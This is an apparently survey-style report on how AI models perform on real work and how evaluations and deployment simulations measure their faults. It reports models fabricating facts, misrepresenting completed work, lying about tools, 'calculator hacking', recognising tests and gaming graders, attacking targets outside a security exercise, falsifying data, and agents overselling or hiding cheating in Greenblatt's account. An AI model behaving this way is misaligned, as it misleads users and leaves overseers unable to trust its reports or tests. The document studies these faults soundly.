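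The Center's examples show how the work still falls short. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that held the stone were crudely rounded. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. This was a failure of conduct as well as ability, because the picture made it look as if GPT-5.5 had done work it had not done.

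The models' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. The models still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they could finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours. On software tasks, by contrast, longer work tends to be harder for AI.

### All-or-nothing scoring

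The tasks in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, are similar to the finance director's request for a restructuring plan. The benchmark has 91 tasks from office projects that last several weeks, and the model has to find what it needs in thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met more of the rubric criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3 per cent of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria.

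Weaker models missed relevant files or produced something unusable, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. A director might notice a missing file at once but overlook a wrong redundancy cost if checking it meant comparing a contract with an email from March.

All-or-nothing scoring makes a large difference to such results. If a task has *k* criteria and a model meets each one independently with probability *q*, the chance that it meets them all is

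$$q^k$$

If errors were independent, a model that meets 88 per cent of criteria would complete about 28 per cent of tasks with ten criteria each, but only about 2 per cent of tasks with thirty. In practice, errors are not independent, because a model that misreads the brief may fail several criteria at once. Rox, a company that sells software for sales teams, found a similar pattern in a benchmark of 36 sales tasks. Most leading models averaged 85 to 91 per cent but fully completed only about 30 per cent of the tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%*.

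Which score matters depends on how easily the user can find the mistakes. If a plan meets 19 of 20 requirements and the director knows which one it misses, most of the work is done, but if the director doesn't know, someone has to check all 20, which could take as long as writing the plan. All-or-nothing scoring alone can't explain the contrast with mathematics, because FrontierMath also gives no credit for nearly correct solutions.

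### Two graders for the same work

A model might score well on a benchmark but badly at real work because the tasks or the graders differ. Having a program and a person judge the same piece of work isolates the effect of the grader.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that opened the files a model produced, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept them. The Center adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3 per cent, and then applied it to two newer models.

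| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects and the judge accepted 43, so the judge accepted at least 28 that people rejected. If a developer had used it as a grader in training, at least 65 per cent of the rewards would have gone to unacceptable work. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could still help a developer choose between two models.

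Discovering that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake required opening the 3D file in the right program and looking at the shapes. Agents are still poor at using such software, which limited the judge as well as the models it was grading. The newer models' work may also have looked better than it was, which would explain why a judge adjusted on older models' work became too generous.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a similar comparison for code. In a study published in March 2026, it asked maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, to review fixes that AI agents had written for a popular benchmark. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after comments. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency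 in their decisions. Much of coding training rewards models for passing such tests.

### Developers working with AI

A programmer can save time by using parts of a fix that is later rejected, or spend more time on an accepted fix than it saves. Randomised trials measure the effect of AI on working time directly. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

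METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested instead that AI saved developers time. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The trial therefore probably missed some of the work on which AI helped most.

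In these trials, unlike in tests where a model works alone, a developer can correct the model, ignore it, or use it only for the parts it does well, so the benefit can be large even if none of the model's fixes are ready to use. The first trial also shows that users can be wrong about whether AI helps at all. Both trials used models much older than today's leading models.

### Why the scores are low

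Models do not yet do well on office work that a program can check, which suggests that grading is not the main difficulty. Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted a benchmark in which agents use business systems to do work in areas such as human resources and customer service, and a program checks whether the databases end up in the right state. Fable 5 led with 51 per cent when the benchmark launched in July. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a similar test, in which each task takes place in a small simulated company. Zapier, which sells automation software, scores only the resulting data, not the agent's account of what it did. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result on human resources tasks, at 43 per cent.

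| Test | How the work is scored | Best reported result |
|---|---|---:|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Check of the final answer | 98% |
| Epoch's own tasks, October | Share of rubric criteria met | 65% |
| Business systems | Check of the final databases | 51% |
| AutomationBench, human resources | Check of the resulting data | 43% |
| Revenue Bench | Share of tasks fully completed | about 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Comparison with a professional's work | 15.8% |
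| AA-Briefcase | Share of tasks with every criterion met | 3% |

The low scores on checkable office work suggest that the difficulty of grading work is not the only problem. The models may have had too little practice with these systems, or they may lose track of jobs with many connected steps. If the first explanation is right, the scores should rise quickly, since developers can easily train on tasks that a program can check. They also have a reason to, because OpenAI included AutomationBench among the benchmarks in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Under the same explanation, scores on Epoch's open-ended tasks should rise more slowly.

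In Epoch AI's February trial, Ho found writing an article easier than building the web interface, but he forecast that AI would take about a year longer to master writing. Writing is less profitable than coding and its quality is harder to measure, so he thought AI companies would have more trouble improving their models' writing.

Missing information could also explain some of the failures. Ho thought Claude knew too little about his writing preferences. In the October trial, the models received the background information a new employee would get, but a new employee can also ask questions and learn the organisation's habits over several months. Ho's 40 comments and the chart examples gave the models some of this information and it was not enough, which is some evidence that missing information isn't the whole explanation. However, the trials didn't test the same model on the same task with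 and without the information.

Better tools probably helped on the Remote Labor Index. For the latest tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. It also added a second agent to criticise the work, because the first often overrated its own work. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Since the setup changed along with the models, the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent doesn't show how much the models improved. Running an old model in the new setup would separate the effect of the setup from that of the models.

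The standard may be too strict in some cases. If a second freelancer repeated one of the projects, the work would presumably sometimes be worse than the first freelancer's, so even a good professional might score well below 100 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. A competent professional would almost certainly score above 16 per cent, though. On Epoch's 11 tasks, a qualified outsider with one attempt might also miss some criteria, because an outsider doesn't know what colleagues want as well as an experienced employee does. Grading such outsiders' work on the same tasks, without telling the graders who did it, would show how much of the missing 35 points comes from the standard.

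One comparison suggests that a model's score depends more on the kind of work tested than on whether the benchmark uses human work as its standard. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, compares models' results on realistic tasks from many occupations with those of industry experts. Ho noted that GPT-5.2 performed about as well as the experts. On the Remote Labor Index, which also uses professionals' work as its standard, the same model reached only 2.5 per cent. The two benchmarks differ in several ways, including the length of the work and the software it needs. Ho's explanation is that benchmarks tend to consist of tidy, self-contained tasks because these are easier to score.

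These tests can't show directly how much of the shortfall comes from a lack of training on similar work. Companies with closed models don't disclose which tasks they trained them on, and none of the tests compares two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on similar work. Researchers can measure the effects of separate graders and all-or-nothing scoring without that information, and both effects are large.

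### What the fast improvement means

The models are improving quickly at some of this work. On the Remote Labor Index, the number of successful projects rose from 6 to 38 in about nine months, so the remaining failures are unlikely to reflect a fixed limit. One possible explanation for the gains is that practice on checkable tasks made models better at work they never trained on. Another is that developers started training them on similar work.

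There is some reason to suspect that new training tasks have raised scores. Kourabi and Patel reported that developers have been spending more on design and music, and many of the freelance projects are in design, audio and video. A developer that bought training tasks in these fields would improve its model's score without making the model any better at moving the museum volunteer's catalogue.

A test released after a model was trained can help separate the two explanations. Mantell and Stewart describe tests in which an agent plays the strategy game *Slay the Spire* by clicking on the screen. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty. The game is almost ten years old, so the models' training data may include a great deal about it. Epoch therefore also tested them on the sequel, which came out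 in 2026. At its hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35 per cent of runs, while top human players win about 95 per cent.

The sequel shares much with the original, so this is evidence that ability carries over to a closely related task. An equivalent test for office work would use projects from an organisation that had never shared its files, in a field for which nobody sells training tasks. If models improved there as fast as they did on the freelance projects, general ability would better explain the gains. If they improved only in fields where training tasks are sold, the rising scores would be weak evidence of progress on work that developers have left out of training.

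## Observed behaviour in real use

Even a test built from real freelance projects depends on someone choosing the projects. Developers can avoid much of this selection by studying conversations people have already had with their models. In June 2026, OpenAI published a study that used such conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real use. In April 2026, a researcher who gives AI agents unusually long and difficult jobs reported that the agents often oversell their work and leave parts of it undone.

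### How deployment simulation works

In deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues use a new model to continue old conversations. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, they randomly selected user messages from ChatGPT conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They cut off each conversation after the selected message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Because the selection was random, the sample contains each kind of request about as often as people make it.

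Next, an automated audit searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list. The researchers added any new ones, then finalised the instructions for the grader, a GPT-5 model that decided whether each reply showed a given fault. The share of replies with the fault was the forecast of how common that fault would be in real use. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the same grader applied the same instructions to its real conversations, so a change in how faults were counted couldn't explain any difference between forecast and outcome.

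The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and tracked 20 faults. Eleven involve harmful replies, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine involve honesty. The table gives six examples, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
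| Misrepresenting how much work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Fabricating facts, the most common of the 20 faults, occurred in about 1 reply in 310. The grader counts a statement as fabricated when the model's written reasoning indicates that it isn't true. If a model's reasoning stopped indicating when its statements were untrue, the measured rate would fall even if the model were no more honest.

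### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues express the error of a forecast as the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller one:

$$\text{error}=\max\left(\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{actual}}},\;\frac{r_{\text{actual}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}\right)$$

OpenAI reports that the median forecast in the study was off by a factor of 1.5, which is equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.67 when the real rate is 10. The forecast for lying about tools was off by 4 per cent, although the rate had more than tripled since GPT-5.2. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

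Knowing whether a fault will become more or less common may be enough to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI could already estimate this using a set of difficult prompts, collected because earlier models had responded badly to them. The researchers compared this method with the simulation on nine kinds of harmful content across three changes of model, which makes 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation's one error was predicting that sexual content would become less common with GPT-5.2, when it actually rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies.

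The comparison makes the simulation look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because developers learn only after release which rates changed a lot. Over all 27 cases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. Three of the prompts' misses were on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so they predicted no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 17 of 24 cases and the prompts in 16. The simulation's advantage was therefore mostly in the larger changes and in extremism, which the difficult prompts failed to trigger.

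An even simpler forecast is that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was no better. The score penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed number of cases. For rare faults, the simulation's penalty minus the penalty for assuming no change is approximately

$$q\ln\frac{b}{p}+p-b$$

where *p* is the simulation's forecast, *b* is the previous model's rate and *q* is the rate that occurred. A positive result favours the assumption of no change. With rates per 100,000 replies, lying about tools gives about −97, fabricating facts about +100 and calculator hacking about +57. All 20 faults together give about +65, so a few large errors determined the result. Without fabricated facts, the total would have favoured the simulation.

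Many fault rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a prediction of no change is hard to improve on. The simulation came closer to the actual rate than that prediction for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9, partly because the simulation has a consistent bias.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. Neither set was significantly better than assuming no change. Only the second was significantly better than forecasts from the difficult prompts, and its lead shrank when the researchers corrected a mistake that had weakened those forecasts. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

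### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The requests then matched real use, so any difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. They measured the effect of changed requests by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies in old conversations with those in new ones.

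The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the live product's, and they have since corrected this. Tools are a more lasting problem. A web search repeated a month later may return different pages, and a file the model tries to open may have changed.

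This is fairly good news about distribution shift from one release to the next, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were only about three months apart and served the same kind of user in the same product. We can infer little from the result about a new product, or about the much larger difference between training tasks and real use. Even within one deployment, the rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week than between successive models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but it still suggests that developers should use the most recent conversations they have.

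Agents are harder to simulate because one session can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the researchers want to forecast, such as deleted files or leaked data. They instead had a second model write the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model was given the real and simulated versions of a session and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly chose the simulated version only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, when the model writing the responses could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might still find differences.

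### Calculator hacking

The audit of simulated replies is meant to catch faults that nobody has thought to test for. Only one new kind of fault turned up in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases. It was called calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 did calculations in its web browser and presented them as searches.

OpenAI traced calculator hacking to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, according to a company passage that the forum user Jayjader quoted. The passage also says that calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. This is unusually direct evidence that a mistake in training rewards can change how a model behaves in ordinary conversations, where nothing rewards that behaviour.

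When the audit was applied retrospectively, it found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1's replies to old GPT-5 conversations, so OpenAI could have discovered the fault before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it covers only one fault, and a fairly common one. Their worst forecast was later for the same fault. The simulation predicted that it would become much rarer with GPT-5.4, but it became about three times as common. The fault depends on how the model uses its browser, so it is probably sensitive to small differences between the simulation and the real product. An audit may therefore reveal such a fault without giving a usable estimate of how often it will occur.

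### Tests that models recognise

Replaying real conversations also helps because models can easily tell most tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 full records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or ordinary use. They also used a separate monitor to look for metagaming, meaning reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

| Source of sessions | Classed as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
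|---|---:|---:|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |

For each curated test, GPT-5.2 recognised between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the sessions as tests. It seems to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real sessions that it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

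Suppose a model behaved well only when it thought it was being tested. If it recognised tests as accurately as GPT-5.2 does, it would behave well in nearly every test but in only about 5 per cent of real use. Good results on tests like these can't rule this out. GPT-5.2's accuracy doesn't show that it happens, though, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during the task. In the AIME sessions, GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about grading. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

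A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a greater problem for tests of conduct than for tests of ability. A model that recognises a test of honesty may behave more honestly than usual, but recognising a mathematics contest would probably not change how it solves the problems. For example, Kutasov and colleagues' safety training nearly eliminated misbehaviour in invented dilemmas, but if their model recognised the dilemmas as tests, its behaviour in real use may have changed less.

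The effect can also go the other way, if a model acts carelessly because it believes nothing is at stake. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes simulated security challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute. When the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour.

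The same report includes tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

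Deployment simulation may also be losing some of its advantage. When OpenAI simulated Astra on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of sessions. The rate was 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. The simulated tools may explain some of this awareness, since a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 42.6 per cent of the time. Astra had 53 per cent fewer serious faults than Sol, and the difference was about the same in tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. However, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, so Astra may recognise more tests than it mentions.

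### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have to rely on public conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9 per cent of the time about which of two OpenAI models would show less of a given fault, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

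Outsiders also can't read the full reasoning of most commercial models. When the grader couldn't see this reasoning, its average error for faults such as dishonesty rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In a companion analysis, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error grew most for concealed uncertainty, roughly tripling. A confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts, so the grader has little evidence of those doubts without the reasoning.

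GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, although the people in those conversations had been talking to much older models. A public collection of conversations can therefore reveal faults specific to a new model.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged the replies to 10,000 prompts and flagged anything it considered misaligned. Anthropic's researchers had also tested 11 of the models with Petri, a tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those models were almost identical. This could mean that everyday faults predict serious ones, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that it could also mean that Petri's overall scores depend largely on everyday faults, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour. GPT-5.4 may also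 have favoured OpenAI's models, although using an older OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the ranking.

### Faults that show in users' reactions

An earlier OpenAI method uses people's reactions to find unknown faults. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. They then considered whether ChatGPT had done something to cause this, quoted the evidence and grouped similar cases. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

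One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear whether it should remove certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without checking or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. A grader that saw only the request and the code could easily have passed the code. Another user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT described a different, weaker earthquake and kept insisting on it when the user objected. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the obvious next step instead of doing it, though none of those replies was a serious fault alone.

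The method depends on users reacting to faults, so it can miss those they don't notice at the time. A finance director might be delighted with a restructuring plan and discover months later that the redundancy costs were wrong. Sheahan reports that the judges found some faults users seemed unaware of, but the search still starts from conversations in which the user's mood worsens. If, for example, mood worsened in a tenth of conversations, and those were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would contain only about 18 per cent of violations.

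Sheahan used mood only to choose which conversations to inspect, not as a training target, which avoids the faults that training on users' approval can cause. More capable judge models did better on a test set that human experts had rated for severity, so the method should improve with newer models.

### A researcher's report of overselling

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes what he saw while using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as agents, mostly without counting how often it happened. The models often played down problems or left work unfinished and said it was done. On very difficult tasks, they sometimes cheated without making this clear. These problems occurred mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program.

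In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to a different way of handling simultaneous operations, so that users could interrupt the program. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and it didn't add the ability to interrupt. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its summary, the model described keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really made the conversion, it said it had not.

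Another time, a model ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages and reported that the task was complete. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the machines. In a third case, several agents had worked separately on a problem with a numerical score, and he asked a model to combine their solutions. One agent had cheated to get its score. The model had this information but didn't point it out clearly until he asked. By then, he had wasted effort on the combined version.

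Greenblatt tried giving the models a checklist to complete before stopping, and a program that kept them running until they declared the work finished. Sometimes they declared it finished when it wasn't. A second model acting as a reviewer helped more, but agents' reports could mislead reviewers too, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could get better reviews despite achieving less. Where the faults were strongest, measures tailored to the problem resolved about 80 per cent of one aspect and about 50 per cent of another.

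He thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If a grader notices a failed attempt more easily than a missing one, a model can score better by skipping the hardest part and not mentioning it. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and believes it is mostly a set of habits that worked in training, not a plan to deceive or sabotage. He isn't sure that better grading on the existing training tasks would remove it completely.

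The explanation fits the examples, especially the tendency to skip parts whose absence is hard to notice. But Greenblatt has not seen how Anthropic trained these models, and some of the faults may come from limited ability. For instance, Opus 4.5 often stopped when it was close to the limit on how much text it can handle at once. The model reported the omission when asked directly, which suggests that it could recognise it, though it may not have checked for it until then.

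Greenblatt gives several reasons not to generalise from his experience. He often runs agents for long periods without supervision, on jobs near the limit of what they can do, and he expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Nearly all his evidence concerns Anthropic's models. He began using Opus 4.6 at about the time his own work changed, so he can't say whether the model or the tasks caused the increase in cheating he saw.

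### Disagreement and later evidence

A LessWrong essay, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, accepts that the faults are real but describes them as reflexes. If Opus were pursuing its user's approval, it should stop overselling once it understood that the user disliked it. The author finds that Opus readily acknowledges the user's dislike but keeps overselling. A commenter replied that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and that cheating is fairly common in everyday coding as well. The author accepted both points but still thought that the behaviour depends on context and occurs in only part of real use. If the faults are reflexes, training on the situations that trigger them might remove them, but a model that adapts to its grader might learn to oversell in ways that the new grader also misses.

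Later reports show similar faults in other companies' models. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol described the model changing a research draft to say falsely that it had computed and verified an equation. GPT-5.5's misleading bathroom picture in the Remote Labor Index is another example, from a task that is hard to grade.

OpenAI's figures for ordinary chat are much lower than a reader of Greenblatt's account might expect. About 1 in 390 GPT-5.4 replies misrepresented how much work was complete. But most chat replies don't involve a long job that a model could leave half done, and these figures exclude conversations with attached files. A long job also gives a model many chances to misrepresent its progress. If each of 100 steps independently carried the same risk as a chat reply, about 23 per cent of jobs would contain at least one misrepresentation.

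The simulation of Astra on employees' coding tasks is closer to Greenblatt's kind of work. The monitor flagged less serious misbehaviour, which includes overstating success, in 13.6 per cent of tasks for Astra and 19.5 per cent for Sol. In a separate test that OpenAI designed to provoke dishonesty about coding work, Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. These results suggest progress in a few months, although the flags also cover faults other than overstating success, and Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

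Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that, by April 2027, the faults he described would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45 per cent chance that they would virtually disappear by then. Both forecasts are for tasks as difficult for future models as his were for Opus. He thought it very likely that similar faults would persist where experts often disagree and checking the work is almost as hard as doing it.

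OpenAI's coding results don't test that last prediction. Researchers could simulate an agent that writes restructuring plans, but someone would still have to decide which plans oversold their results. If an AI grader did this and flagged fewer plans from a newer model, that model might be more honest or might be better at convincing the grader.

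## Trials of training closer to real use

If poor grading of hard-to-check work causes much of the overselling that Greenblatt saw, better grading is an obvious remedy. Developers have also tried training on more varied tasks and learning from users' reactions, and several methods could in principle let them train on private work. Each approach makes training more like real use in some respects but has side effects.

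### Grading against a rubric or a reference answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* compared several ways of scoring open-ended medical answers. All the models started from the same Qwen model with 7 billion weights. They trained on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors, and then answered 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
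| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points to the simple mark, and the two together added 12. In a related experiment, rubrics specific to each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct. For a restructuring plan, the developer could have a model write a rubric without a reference answer (the fourth row). One reason for caution is that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers in training and also judged the main results, so a model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini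 scores highly would have looked better than it was.

When a reference answer exists but a program can't check responses against it, a second model can. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained a 7-billion-weight verifier that receives the question, the last line of the response and the reference answer, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The reward can be this verdict or the probability that the verifier assigns to a match. Under the second option, a probability of 70 per cent earns the response 0.7, so a doubtful match earns less than a clear one.

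Su and colleagues tested the method on university exam questions from subjects such as law, medicine and economics, after removing the multiple-choice options. In the 2025 version of the paper, they compared the verifier with a simple rule that passed any response containing the reference answer. With 20,000 training questions, the model trained with the rule got 26.2 per cent of the test questions right, and the model trained with the verifier got 30.8 per cent. With 100,000 questions, the verifier model's score rose to 35.0 per cent, but the rule model's fell to 16.9 per cent because the rule was too crude to grade the answers.

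A larger Qwen model judged the test answers and was also used to train the verifier, so the two may make the same mistakes. Its judgments closely matched GPT-4o's, which is some reassurance. A more basic limit is that exam questions have agreed answers. The verifier only has to recognise the agreed answer in different words, which is much easier than deciding whether a new plan for a company is good.

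### Scoring without a grader

Some methods use the reference answer but have no grader. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called VeriFree, in which the model reasons about a question as usual. The training program then replaces the model's answer with the reference answer and uses the probability the model assigns to the reference answer as the reward.

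The reason this works is simple if only one answer *y\** is correct. Suppose the model has written some reasoning *z* about question *x* and is about to give an answer *y*. An ordinary checker would give 1 if *y* matches *y\** and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]=\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

where π is the model. The right-hand side is the VeriFree reward. It equals the average score that the model would get by answering many times from the same reasoning, without the luck involved in a single answer.

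If the correct answer is 6 apples, reasoning that leads clearly to 6 might get a reward of 0.9, and reasoning that ends with 7 might get 0.02. Training makes the first kind of reasoning more likely. It also trains the model on the reference answer, weighted by the reward, so the model learns little from a correct answer that follows bad reasoning.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model's overall score from 59.8 to 67.2 per cent and its law score from 31.4 to 37.3 per cent. Training with a separate verifier gave an overall score of 65.9 per cent. A model trained without any mathematics questions still improved at mathematics.

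However, Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it becomes tiny for long answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53, but a 500-token answer has one of about 10⁻²³. *RLPR* (2025) avoids this limit by using the probabilities of the individual tokens instead of their product.

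JEPO, a method from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, uses an inequality to handle longer answers such as mathematical proofs:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_z[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)]\ge \mathbb{E}_z[\log \pi(y^*\mid x,z)]$$

Raising the right-hand side raises the minimum possible value of the left. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the 500-token answer scores about −53 instead of almost exactly zero. JEPO did as well as RLVR on mathematics with checkable answers. It did better on collections that included proofs, partly because RLVR could use only some of the data. The tests measured how closely answers matched the references and the probability the model assigned to them, so they don't establish that a new proof is valid.

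All of these methods still need a good answer to compare with. They also work poorly for restructuring plans, because good plans can differ so much. If a model's reasoning led to closing a warehouse but the reference plan kept it open, the reference plan would be improbable given that reasoning. The reasoning would then receive almost no reward, even if closing the warehouse was the better idea.

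### How models learn to please the grader

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic grading. They conclude that what matters most is whether the model can learn to cause the errors. Suppose a grader passes a fraction ρ₊ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ₋ of right ones, at random. The average difference in score between right and wrong answers is then

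$$J=1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

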